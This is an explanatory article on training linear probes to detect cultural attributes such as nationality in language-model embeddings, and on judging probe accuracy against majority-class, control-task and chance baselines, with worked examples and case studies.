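# Linear probes for cultural attributes in sentence embeddings, and how to read their accuracy against a baseline

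## How a linear probe on sentence embeddings works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text, called the attribute, from the numbers a language model computes for that text. The attribute can be grammatical, such as the tense of the main verb, or concern the text's background, such as the country whose customs it describes. The model stays fixed while the classifier trains. If the classifier predicts the attribute correctly on new texts, the numbers carry some information about it, though it is harder to tell how much of that information is due to the model.

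Researchers who study culture in language models use probes to investigate a common complaint, that the output looks culturally flat. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026), open-source models asked for the supreme sky god reliably answer Zeus for Greece and Jupiter for Rome, but do much worse with Finnish or Mesopotamian tradition. The wrong answers alone don't reveal the cause. The model's internal numbers may never have separated the Finnish gods from the Greek ones, which Chelombitko and colleagues call representational flattening. Or the distinction may have been there but got lost on the way to the output, which they call decoding flattening. Fixing the first requires giving the model new information, while in the second the model already has the information but it doesn't reach the output. A probe can help tell the two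 apart because it reads the internal numbers directly.

### Where the method comes from

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea to Köhn and to Gupta and colleagues, who in 2015 trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The linear version gets its name from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Working on image recognition, Alain and Bengio attached a separate linear classifier to each of many layers of a network and compared these classifiers to thermometers placed at different points. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error on validation images fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

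Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) applied the approach to whole sentences in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*. Using 200,000 sentences from Wikipedia, they tried to predict how long a sentence was, whether it contained a given word, and which of two words came first. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) extended this to ten tasks in *What you can cram into a single vector*, each with 100,000 training sentences and equal numbers of every label. Both groups used small neural networks rather than linear probes for most of their results, though Conneau and colleagues then repeated theirs with a linear classifier. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this kind of work flourished between 2016 and 2019; probes for cultural attributes came later.

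### Texts and their labels

A probing experiment starts with labelled texts. Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) give a small, complete example in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*. They wrote 45 prompts asking for the introduction to a research article and combined each with six personas, three British and three Chinese. Gemma 3 4b, a small open model from Google, then generated 270 introductions, 135 per nationality. Each introduction is labelled with the nationality of its persona, so the label records the researchers' instruction to the model rather than who wrote the text.

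Other studies label their data differently. Chelombitko and colleagues identified the figure who fills each of 27 mythological roles, such as the sun god, in ten traditions. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) used statements about cultural practices, each labeled with one of 22 countries, and removed the countries' names from the text so that the probe could not rely on them.

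In nearly all such work, researchers use a proxy for culture that is easier to record, usually country or nationality. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) reviewed 57 papers on culture and language technology from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36% used nationality. In 28% of the papers, the researchers conceded that their proxy was too coarse to capture variation within a group.

Cultural labels can group together people who differ. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) describes one benchmark that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and another that equates Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture", which overlooks people living elsewhere. Language, the other common stand-in for culture, has the same problem. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a medical question in Spanish, which might come from a physician in Madrid,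 a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. These people use different health systems and differ in some of their beliefs about illness.

Using country as a stand-in for culture can make a probe's score too high or too low. The probe can score well by recognizing cities, currencies and ministries, which identify a country but reveal little about how people live there. It can also lose points for answers that aren't really mistakes. Drinking mate is as Uruguayan as it is Argentine, but if the dataset labels a sentence about it "Argentina", the answer "Uruguay" counts as an error. The score also can't reflect regional or religious differences within a country, because both sides carry the same label. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends treating such stand-ins as partial windows. That seems about right, since a country probe provides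 evidence about countries, and any conclusion about culture needs a separate argument.

### From a text to one list of numbers

The classifier needs an input of constant size, but texts vary in length. A sentence embedding solves this by representing a whole text, whether one sentence or several paragraphs, as a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector.

There are two ways to get one. The first is to use a dedicated embedding model, such as the multilingual encoder LaBSE, whose developers trained it to turn a text into a single vector so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. The other is to take an ordinary language model and combine its hidden states. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each of its layers it computes one vector, the hidden state, for every token. In Gemma 3 4b each hidden state has 2,560 numbers. Reducing all the hidden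 states of a text to one vector is called pooling, and the simplest rule takes their average:

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Here h₁ to hₙ are the hidden states of the text's n tokens at a chosen layer, and e is the embedding. Jackson and colleagues did this separately at each of 35 layers.

A vector from this second route was not meant to summarise a text, which may matter. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) tried to reconstruct embeddings of short sentences like "the actor will see the chef" from only the subject, verb and object. Their reconstruction accounted for over 90% of the variation in vectors from three dedicated embedding models, but only over 60% for three language models, where they used the hidden state at the full stop. They tentatively suggest that the difference arises because those hidden states were not optimised to represent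 sentences.

The choice of pooling rule can change a probe's result. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares averaging with two other rules. One uses the last token's hidden state, which is a reasonable summary because, in these models, each token's vector takes in everything before it. The other takes the largest value in each dimension across all tokens, which preserves signals that only a few tokens carry but is sensitive to outliers. Averaging dilutes those signals because it treats all tokens alike. The last token worked best for recognising sentences on environmental matters, and the maximum worked best for social and governance topics. Dilution is also a concern when probing for culture. If a 200-word story mentions one Finnish dish and gives no other sign of where it is set, the few tokens that matter contribute very little to the average.

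*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) made a broader comparison of 19 pooling rules, using three language models and 17 properties of text such as toxicity and academic tone. It measured each probe's AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen passage with the property a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it (0.5 is guessing). The best rule averaged 0.780, slightly above the last token's 0.764. But for properties of medium difficulty the gap was between 0.042 and 0.113, enough to change a conclusion. None of the 17 properties was cultural, so how much pooling matters for cultural attributes is still unknown.

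Averaging word vectors also encodes the length of the text in the embedding. Adi and colleagues found that averages of word vectors predicted a sentence's length class with 45% to 65% accuracy, where always guessing the most common class would give about 20%. Replacing every word with a random one barely reduced the accuracy, so it did not depend on particular words. Word vectors point in many directions and partly cancel when added, so the average shrinks towards the overall mean as the text grows. If the vectors were independent and centred on zero, an average of n of them would have a typical size of 1/√n times that of a single vector, so a text four times as long would give an embedding half the size. If the Japanese texts in a dataset are longer than the Brazilian ones, a probe on averaged embeddings can therefore use length to tell them apart, and its accuracy can be mistaken for evidence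 of cultural information. Jackson and colleagues reduced this risk by having the model write all its texts to similar specifications, and they found no significant difference in sentence count between the two nationalities.

When two texts differ only in their last token, every earlier token has the same hidden state in both, so the difference between the two averages is the difference between the last tokens' hidden states divided by the text's length. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) confirms this on 5,030 true and false claims. Removing the division raised the AUROC of one type of probe by 0.022. A culture dataset built from templates that end in the name of a country or dish would have the same problem.

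### Which models the culture probes read

Most recent culture probes take the hidden states of language models as input, including those in the work of Jackson and colleagues, the work of Chelombitko and colleagues, and the 22-country study. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also uses such a probe, to separate questions whose answer depends on the culture from those whose answer does not.

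Published probes for culture or nationality on dedicated multilingual sentence encoders are hard to find, and there may be none. Some related work probes encoders for language instead. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) uses linear classifiers to predict a text's language from LaBSE embeddings at an early, a middle and the last layer. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) does something similar with 13 languages on two encoders that match captions to images, and reports accuracies of 99.7% and 99.8%. Language is much easier to predict than culture, though, because the words themselves differ between languages.

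Other researchers use dedicated encoders on cultural material but train no probe. For *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (2026), three models described 3,000 street scenes, first neutrally and then from the viewpoint of seven world regions. An encoder turned the 72,000 descriptions into embeddings, and the researchers measured how far each regional description lay from the neutral one. That distance shows that the prompt changed the text, but not that anyone could identify the region from a new description. The survey *CultureMINE* (2026) lists many similar comparative uses, such as measuring how similar cultures are or detecting bias, and notes that some researchers avoid embeddings altogether because of the embeddings' own biases. Results from language models' hidden states may well hold for dedicated encoders, but someone would need to test that.

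### The classifier and its training

With K possible labels and embeddings of d numbers, a linear probe is the function

p = softmax(We + b)

W is a table of weights with K rows and d columns, and b is a list of K constants. For each label, the probe multiplies every number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the products, and adds that label's constant, which gives K scores. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e ≈ 2.718 to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The probe predicts the label with the highest probability.

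Training means finding the W and b that make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −(average of log p(correct label)) + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the cross-entropy. It is near zero when the probe gives the correct labels probabilities close to 1, and it grows quickly as those probabilities approach 0. The second term, the L2 penalty, is the sum of all squared weights times a constant λ, and it discourages extreme weights. As Alain and Bengio point out, the problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The training procedure is therefore rarely the cause of a low score, which is an advantage over neural-network probes.

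Some studies, including work by Chelombitko and colleagues, use ridge regression instead, which replaces the cross-entropy with squared error and needs no gradual training. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) describes such a probe. If the rows of a matrix E are the training embeddings, and the matrix Y has a 1 in the column of each text's correct label and 0 elsewhere, the best weights (written with one column per label) are (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹EᵀY.

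Researchers judge the probe on texts it did not train on. This is essential with large embeddings, because when each text has more numbers than there are training texts, a linear classifier can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even random ones. Jackson and colleagues, for example, had 216 training texts and 2,560 numbers for each. Accuracy on the training texts is therefore uninformative. Researchers usually split the data three ways. They train the probe on the first part, choose settings such as λ or the layer on the second (the validation texts), and compute the final accuracy, the share of texts the probe labels correctly, on the third (the test texts).

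When data are scarce, cross-validation can replace a fixed validation set by holding out a different part of the training texts in each round. Jackson and colleagues rescaled each of the 2,560 numbers to the same mean and spread, chose a layer by cross-validation, and then used their 54 test texts once, at that layer. Reporting the best of 35 layers on the test texts would have inflated the result. The split should also keep closely related texts in the same set. In their task on verb tense, Conneau and colleagues made sure that no target verb form appeared in both the training and the test sentences, because otherwise a probe could do well by memorizing particular words. A culture dataset should separate names and dishes in the same way.

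### A small example by hand

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and the labels are Mexico and Japan. Four texts serve for training:

| Text | Label | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mexico | (2, 1) |
| B | Mexico | (1, 0) |
| C | Japan | (−1, 1) |
| D | Japan | (0, 2) |

All weights start at zero. Both labels then have a probability of ½ for every text, and the cross-entropy is log 2, or 0.693. One step of gradient descent moves the weights for Mexico towards the Mexican texts and away from the Japanese ones. Each text counts in proportion to the probe's error on it, which is ½ for all four. The change is

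¼ × [½(2, 1) + ½(1, 0) − ½(−1, 1) − ½(0, 2)] = (0.5, −0.25)

With a step size of 1, these are the new weights for Mexico. The weights for Japan are the opposite, (−0.5, 0.25), and the constants stay at zero because the errors cancel. For an embedding (x, y), the Mexico score minus the Japan score is x − 0.5y. If this difference is positive, the probe predicts Mexico.

Text A gets 1.5, B gets 1, C gets −1.5 and D gets −1, so all four are on the correct side of zero. The softmax gives the correct label a probability of 0.82 for A and C and 0.73 for B and D, and the cross-entropy drops to 0.257.

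The test set in this example has four texts. Two are Mexican, at (1.5, 1) and (2, 0), with differences of 1 and 2, and the probe classifies both correctly. It also correctly classifies a Japanese text at (−0.5, 0.5), which has a difference of −0.75. The other Japanese text, at (1, 1), has a difference of 0.5, so the probe wrongly predicts Mexico with a probability of 0.62. The test accuracy is three out of four, or 75%.

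The penalty keeps the weights from growing without limit. Multiplying all the weights in the example by ten would change no answer, but it would push the training cross-entropy almost to zero, so training without a penalty would keep increasing the weights forever. With λ = 0.1, the same multiplication raises the penalty from about 0.06 to 6.25, which is more than the cross-entropy falls.

### Why linear, and what a linear probe misses

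The probe in the example only drew a straight line, and this simplicity is an advantage. A more powerful classifier might work out the attribute itself from other information in the embedding, and its accuracy would then reflect the classifier's ability as much as the model's representation. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gives this reason for preferring linear probes. The researchers also tried nonlinear probes, which were more accurate but led to the same conclusions.

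Another reason to use a linear probe is the linear representation hypothesis about language models, which many researchers accept in some form. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) divides the hypothesis into two claims, that a model stores features as directions that add together and that a linear operation can read them out. If both claims hold for culture, a linear probe is the right kind of tool.

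A linear probe can fail to recover a label even when the embedding fully determines it. Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, with Mexican texts at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and Japanese texts at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A text is Mexican when its two coordinates have the same sign, but no straight line classifies more than three of the four points correctly. A small neural network could classify all four.

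Real embeddings show milder versions of this. For one of their better encoders, Conneau and colleagues report that switching from a neural network to a linear classifier lowered accuracy by less than two points on verb tense (89.5% to 87.8%) but by six points on the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure (51.7% to 45.7%). Agarwal found that a neural probe beat the linear one by at least 0.03 AUROC on several properties, including toxicity, in all three models. Nobody can say in advance whether culture will behave more like tense or grammatical depth, so if a linear probe has low accuracy, a different classifier, layer or pooling rule might still do better.

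### What to compare the accuracy with

Belinkov asks whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low. We can't tell from the score alone, so a claim that an attribute is "decodable" should always state the type of classifier and the baseline. An attribute is decodable if that classifier can predict it from the embeddings of unseen texts better than the baseline, which is a comparison score for the same labels. There are several baselines because a probe can reach a good score in several ways without the model having done anything interesting.

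| Comparison score | How researchers obtain it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-class baseline | Always guess the most common label | Does the probe beat a guess that ignores the text? |
| Control task | Train the same probe on artificial labels that it can learn only by memorising | How much can this probe score through memory alone? |
| Untrained-encoder baseline | Train the same probe on embeddings from a model with random weights | How much of the accuracy depends on what the model learned in training? |
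| Text-only baseline | Train a simple classifier on words or letter sequences, with no embedding | Does the wording already give the label away? |
| Starting accuracy | Run the probe before changing the embeddings or texts | How much did the change remove or add? |

Starting accuracy applies only when researchers change something, such as when they try to erase nationality from the embeddings and then train a new probe to check whether it worked. The other four apply to any probe. None of the five measures whether the model uses the information when it writes. Testing that takes a different kind of experiment.

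## Chance and the majority class: the lowest scores a probe must beat

A probe would get some texts right even if the embeddings contained no information. If a dataset has k labels and the same number of texts for each, guessing without reading the texts gets 1/k of them right on average. Researchers usually call this score chance. It is 50% for two nationalities and 4.5% for 22 countries.

When one label is more common than another, the score from guessing depends on how one guesses. Suppose 90% of the texts are Japanese and 10% Brazilian. Flipping a coin still gives 50%. Guessing each country as often as it occurs gives 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Always answering "Japan" gives 90%, which is called the majority-class baseline, and no strategy that ignores the text can do better. A linear probe can reach this baseline without using the embedding. If all its weights stay at zero, training adjusts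 the constants to the label frequencies, and the probe always predicts the most common label.

The baseline can be high even in a dataset with equal classes. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) gives the example of a student guessing on a multiple-choice exam with K options per question. Predicting that every answer is wrong is correct 1 − 1/K of the time. Similarly, if researchers train a separate yes-or-no probe for each of 22 equally represented countries, a probe for Thailand that always answers "no" is right 95.5% of the time.

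Even with k equal classes, guessing scores 1/k only on average, and on a small test set it can score well above that by luck. To warn neuroscientists about this, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) trained classifiers on random noise in *Exceeding chance level by chance*. With two classes and few samples, accuracy sometimes reached 70% or more. They also used the binomial distribution to calculate how high a score must be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. With two equal classes and 60 items, guessing scores above 60.0% less than one time in 20, and above 70.0% less than one time in 1,000. With 500 items, the one-in-20 threshold falls to 53.6%.

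### Scores that give every label equal weight

Instead of comparing accuracy with a high baseline, researchers can use a score for which the baseline stays low. The simplest is balanced accuracy, also called macro recall. The recall of a label is the share of texts with that label that the probe gets right, and balanced accuracy is the plain average over all labels:

balanced accuracy = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

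In the example, always answering "Japan" gives a recall of 100% for Japan and 0% for Brazil, so the balanced accuracy is 50%. Opitz (2024) shows in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that with k labels, any guesser who ignores the texts scores 1/k on this measure, however unequal the labels are. Balanced accuracy is the accuracy the probe would have if every label were equally common and its error rate on each label stayed the same. It seems to be rare in practice, since it did not appear in the benchmark results that *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) examined.

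Macro-F1 is more common. It also uses precision, which is the share of the probe's predictions of a label that are correct. For each label, F1 combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all labels. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a probe can't get a good score by predicting one label for everything. Always answering "Japan" has a precision of 90% and a recall of 100% for Japan, which gives an F1 of 94.7%. The F1 for Brazil is zero, so the macro-F1 is 47.4%. Guessing can again achieve at most 1/k on average, but here it reaches that limit only by predicting each label as often as it occurs. Macro-F1 also depends on the mix of labels in the test set, because with more Japanese texts, more can be mislabeled as Brazilian, which lowers the precision for Brazil.

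Macro-F1 is calculated in two ways. Some researchers compute F1 for each label and average the results, while others average precision and recall over the labels first and then combine them. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that the two versions can rank classifiers differently and can differ by as much as 0.5. A paper that reports macro-F1 should therefore give the formula, but Opitz found one in fewer than a quarter of 42 overview papers from a series of language-processing competitions. The choice of score can also change which system wins. In a tweet-sentiment competition that ranked systems by balanced accuracy, the most accurate of the top eight came fifth.

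Balanced accuracy and macro-F1 both show when a probe performs poorly on rare labels, but neither makes up for a lack of data. If only six texts carry a label, its recall is calculated from those six alone, and with two labels that recall makes up half of the balanced accuracy score.

### Margin and normalised gain

If a study reports only accuracy, readers can still compare it with the baseline themselves. Let a be the probe's accuracy and b the baseline, both as fractions. The margin is the difference a − b, usually given in percentage points. The normalised gain divides the margin by the largest margin possible:

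normalised gain = (a − b) / (1 − b)

The baseline-adjusted score is 0 when the probe matches the baseline, 1 when it makes no errors, and negative when it does worse than the baseline.

To derive the formula, suppose the probe recognises a share s of the texts and guesses on the rest, where it is right with probability b. Its accuracy is then a = s + (1 − s)b, so s = (a − b)/(1 − b). The normalised gain is therefore the share of texts the probe recognises, provided that it either recognises a text fully or guesses, and that the texts it recognises are no easier to guess than the others. Real probes mostly have partial evidence about many texts, so this interpretation shouldn't be taken too literally.

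Other measures have the same form with a different b. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between two raters, calculates b from how often each label occurs and how often the classifier predicts it. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) took b from a control task with shuffled labels and applied the formula to errors in kilometres. Their linear probes predicted cities' coordinates from representations of the cities' names, with errors 36% to 56% smaller than with shuffled coordinates. The average error across their experiments was still roughly 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres. When they predicted countries' populations from Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the gain was −0.24, so the probe did worse with the real data than with shuffled data.

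*Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) notes that measures corrected for chance are often harder to interpret. It helps to report a and b alongside them, since readers can calculate the other measures from these two.

### The value-orientation probes in GYROval

In *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), the choice of measure changes which model does best. The benchmark has 224 short scenarios, and in each one a language model chooses between two defensible options. Half set obedience against emancipation (autonomy, choice, equality and voice), and half set sacred values against secular ones. Both axes come from the Inglehart–Welzel map of cultures, which is based on the World Values Survey. Didenko and colleagues trained a linear probe for each axis on the hidden states of four open models, using 60 scenarios per axis.

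| Model | Axis | Accuracy | Majority-class baseline | Margin (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Obedient–emancipative | 96.7% | 90.0% | 6.7 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | Obedient–emancipative | 68.3% | 51.7% | 16.6 | 0.34 |
| a-vibe | Obedient–emancipative | 78.3% | 55.0% | 23.3 | 0.52 |
| T-lite | Obedient–emancipative | 95.0% | 63.3% | 31.7 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Sacred–secular | 93.3% | 63.3% | 30.0 | 0.82 |
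| Qwen3-8B | Sacred–secular | 71.7% | 55.0% | 16.7 | 0.37 |
| a-vibe | Sacred–secular | 71.7% | 51.7% | 20.0 | 0.41 |
| T-lite | Sacred–secular | 93.3% | 53.3% | 40.0 | 0.86 |

On the first axis, Gemma's probe has the highest accuracy of all, with 58 of 60 scenarios correct. The baseline, always guessing Gemma's more common label, gets 54 right, so the probe adds only four. Qwen3's probe gets 41 right, ten more than its baseline of 31. Normalised gain, the share of the baseline's errors that the probe removes, is still higher for Gemma (four of six) than for Qwen3 (ten of 29). The paper gives the accuracies, baselines and margins, and the normalised gains follow from them.

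Didenko and colleagues recommend reading the margin over the baseline. This is better than reading accuracy alone, but it assumes that an extra correct answer is worth the same whatever the baseline. Gemma's margin could never have exceeded ten points, so even a perfect probe would have had a smaller margin than Qwen3's. Normalised gain avoids this problem, but it assumes that 100% is achievable and that closing half the remaining gap is equally hard from any starting point. It is also unstable when the gap is small. One scenario changes Gemma's gain by 0.17 and Qwen3's by 0.03. Two more wrong answers would have lowered Gemma's gain from 0.67 to 0.33, just below Qwen3's.

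Gemma's probe would also score higher than Qwen3's on balanced accuracy, though the margin depends on which two scenarios it got wrong. Its balanced accuracy is 83% if both were among the six scenarios with the rarer label, and 98% if both were among the other 54. Qwen3's classes are nearly equal in size, so its probe's balanced accuracy must lie between 67% and 69%.

A lead of four scenarios is also weak evidence that the probe beats the baseline at all. A classifier that is right 90% of the time would get 58 or more out of 60 about 5% of the time. The corresponding probability for Qwen3's score is below 1%, so the evidence for a real signal is stronger for Qwen3, even though its accuracy and normalised gain are lower.

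Both of these probabilities are too favourable to the probes. Didenko and colleagues tried every layer, 42 in Gemma and 36 in each of the others, then chose the best one and reported its accuracy from the same cross-validation scores. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, shows how much such selection can matter. He took brain scans of a person looking at faces and places and swapped the labels in half of the sessions, so that the expected accuracy was 50%. Then he ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. With 12 sessions the scores stayed between 44% and 52%, but with four the best variant reached 71%. Neighbouring layers of a language model have similar hidden states, so 42 layers amount to far fewer than 42 separate attempts, but the best score will still tend to be too high.

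Varoquaux also found that cross-validated accuracy was typically off by about ten points in either direction with 100 samples. Some of this error is unavoidable. Even in the ideal case, where the probe has an independent 75% chance of classifying each test item correctly, the observed accuracy can easily differ from the true accuracy by seven points with 100 items and by about nine with 60.

Didenko and colleagues report no significance tests against the baseline because of how they chose the layers. That decision seems right, but their discussion still describes all eight results as significantly above the baseline. A permutation test could show whether they are. It repeatedly shuffles the labels, reruns the whole analysis, including the choice of layer, and records the best score. Combrisson and Jerbi explain that if the real score beats all of 99 shuffled ones, the result is significant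 at the 1% level. Shuffling doesn't change the number of texts per label, so the test accounts for Gemma's 54 to 6 split.

A bigger problem with comparing these models is that their labels apparently differ. Didenko and colleagues say that the probes recover the "axis label", but each probe was trained on only one axis, and the scenarios have no correct answers. The labels are almost certainly each model's own choices. The baselines on the first axis range from 51.7% to 90.0% for the same 60 scenarios, whereas all four models would share one baseline on each axis if the labels belonged to the scenarios. Didenko and colleagues also attribute Gemma's high baseline to its habit of choosing the emancipative option.

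Gemma gave one kind of answer 54 times and Qwen3 gave neither kind more than 31 times, so the two models' labels must differ on at least 23 of the 60 scenarios. This was likely because Didenko and colleagues picked the scenarios on which the models disagreed most. Since the two probes predict different labels, none of the measures in the table can show which model represents the values better. Comparing each probe with its own baseline is still fair.

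This also changes what a high score means. The probe for Gemma predicts what Gemma will choose, using the hidden states from which Gemma computes that choice. Its best layer on the first axis is number 40 of 42, close to the output, so it may simply be picking up an answer that the model has nearly settled on. It might not even need to distinguish the values. Of the 141 scenarios where a word-based check could tell the two sides apart, 129 have the emancipative or secular option second. In the main experiment, the order of the options was fixed. If it was also fixed for the probes, "about to choose the second option" would be almost the same label as "about to choose the emancipative option". (Didenko and colleagues also edited the hidden states to see whether the choices changed, which is a separate kind of evidence.)

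### Twenty-two countries and a baseline of 4.5%

By contrast, the baseline for the country probe in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* is so low that almost any probe would beat it. The dataset contains 4,334 statements about 22 countries, nearly 200 for each. About half come from CANDLE, a collection of cultural statements from the web, and GPT-4.1 generated the rest. On Gemma-2-9B the best probe reached a macro-F1 of 53.2%, against 4.5% for random guessing. The majority-class baseline is even lower. Because the classes are almost equal in size, always naming the same country would give a macro-F1 of only 0.4%.

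The score is nearly 12 times chance, and with this many statements luck can't explain it. But with 22 labels, a probe can easily beat chance by a wide margin. Suppose a probe could recognise only the region a statement comes from, and couldn't tell Japan from Thailand or Italy from Germany. The 22 countries could form six groups: seven English-speaking countries (the list has England, Scotland and the United Kingdom as separate labels), six in continental Europe including Russia, four in East and Southeast Asia, three around the eastern Mediterranean, and India and Mexico on their own. In a group of seven countries, a guess is right one time in seven, so each group contributes as many correct answers as one fully recognised country. The probe's accuracy would be 6/22, or 27%, which is six times chance.

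The probe on Gemma must be using more than region at its best layer, though this is less clear at the weaker layers. The macro-F1 exceeds 30% at every layer, which the researchers take as evidence that cultural information is present throughout the network. But 30% is not far above what region alone could give, and the probe's mistakes at its best layer are often between neighbouring or culturally related countries, so it probably relies partly on region. The earliest layers are also close to the words themselves, and a simple classifier could place a statement about maple syrup in Canada from its words alone. The study compares its probe only with random guessing, so it can't show how much of the 53.2% such a classifier could get from the wording.

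At the other end of the scale, the best possible score is well below 100%, because many statements fit several countries, as with drinking mate in Argentina and Uruguay. The researchers give the popularity of tea as another example, and they found that a tea-related feature inside Gemma responded to statements from 18 of the 22 countries. Removing the country names probably made more statements ambiguous. One of their examples describes the smooth style of Canadian whisky, and without the word "Canadian" it would fit Scotland or Ireland at least as well.

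If a statement fits m countries equally well, even a perfect classifier gets its label right only one time in m. The ceiling for the whole dataset is the average, over all statements, of the probability of the likeliest country. For instance, if 40% of the statements point to a single country, 30% fit two countries and 30% fit six, the ceiling is

0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × ½ + 0.3 × ⅙ = 0.60

Overlapping labels also lower the accuracy ceiling. Most of what is true of England is also true of the United Kingdom. If statements about the two were completely interchangeable, a perfect classifier would get half of them right, and that alone would lower the ceiling by 4.5 points.

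The normalised gain assumes that a perfect score is possible, so a lower ceiling would change it. For the 22-country probe, the ordinary formula gives (0.532 − 0.045)/(1 − 0.045) = 0.51, if we treat macro-F1 like accuracy, which is reasonable when the classes are this close in size. If the ceiling were 60%, the probe would have achieved 0.88 of the possible gain. Without an estimate of the ceiling, which the researchers don't give, we can't tell whether the result is mediocre or close to the best possible.

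They say that a high score was never the goal and is practically impossible with such statements. That is reasonable, but it means the 53.2% score doesn't show how much information about country Gemma's hidden states lack. To estimate that, researchers could ask people who know the countries to mark every country a statement fits, then count the probe's answer as correct if it names any of them. They would also have to recalculate the guessing baseline, because a random answer would then be right more than 4.5% of the time. Without an estimate of the highest achievable score, it's also hard to compare results before and after a change to the embeddings, since a probe already near that score has little room to improve.

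## What the probe and an untrained encoder can achieve by themselves

A probe that clearly beats the majority-class baseline must be using information in the embeddings, but the model may not have learned anything about the attribute. The probe has thousands of weights and may have memorised which label goes with which word. The embeddings also contain information about the words in the text, which a network with random weights would preserve too. Researchers use control tasks to measure memorisation and untrained encoders to measure what random weights preserve.

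### Fitting any labels in many dimensions

A linear classifier can split the three corners of a triangle into two groups in every possible way, but it can produce only 14 of the 16 labellings of four points on a plane. For the four Mexican and Japanese texts at the corners of a square, the two it can't produce are the labelling by equal signs and its reverse. In general, a linear classifier can produce any labelling of n points in d dimensions if n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on).

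To see why, suppose the probe's score has to be exactly yᵢ for text i, where yᵢ is 1 for one label and −1 for the other. Each text then gives one equation:

w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ

The equations have d + 1 unknowns, the d weights in w and the constant b. If there are at most d + 1 equations and the points are in general position, a solution exists for any labels. With more than two labels, the same argument applies to each label's weights separately.

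Fitting the nationality probe of Jackson and colleagues means solving 216 equations, one per training example, with 2,561 unknowns. Chelombitko and colleagues also trained on 216 examples in each fold of a five-fold cross-validation on 270 mythological names, and even their smallest models have hidden states of well over a thousand numbers. In both studies, some set of weights labels every training example correctly, though a strong penalty on the weights can keep the probe from reaching it.

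A somewhat larger dataset doesn't solve this. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that half of all two-way labellings are still separable when n = 2(d + 1). For embeddings of 2,560 numbers, that is 5,122 texts, more than the 4,334 statements in the entire 22-country dataset. Researchers can also shrink the embeddings. As one control, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaces each hidden state with 64 random weighted sums of its numbers, which lowers the limit for guaranteed separation to 65 texts.

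The usual remedy is to test on unseen texts, but these can consist entirely of words from the probe's training data.

### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests how far a probe can get by memorising words, using a task that it can solve in no other way. The paper studies part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. The probe's input was the word's vector from ELMo, an early language model that computes a vector for each word in its context. The data were about 40,000 sentences of news text with 45 tags.

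The control task assigns each distinct word one random tag, with common tags drawn more often. The word keeps that tag in both the training and test sentences. If "bank" draws the adverb tag, for example, every occurrence of "bank" is labelled an adverb. The same kind of probe is trained on these labels and tested on held-out sentences. Grammar doesn't help predict the random tags, so the probe has to identify each word from its vector and learn which tag it was assigned. The best possible score is roughly the share of test words that also occurred in training. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the control task.

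The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network could memorise almost all of the control task's arbitrary word-tag pairs, so its extra 0.1 points on the real tags are poor evidence of anything encoded in ELMo. The linear probe's 71.2% is also a lot of memorisation for such a simple classifier.

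Hewitt and Liang then cut the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10. This lowered its control accuracy to 80.6% but its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points, so the real task needed little of the network's capacity. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't help (control accuracy was 93.4%).

The control score measures how much the probe can memorise, not how much it memorised when it learned the real tags. Selectivity therefore can't be read as accuracy with the memorised part taken out.

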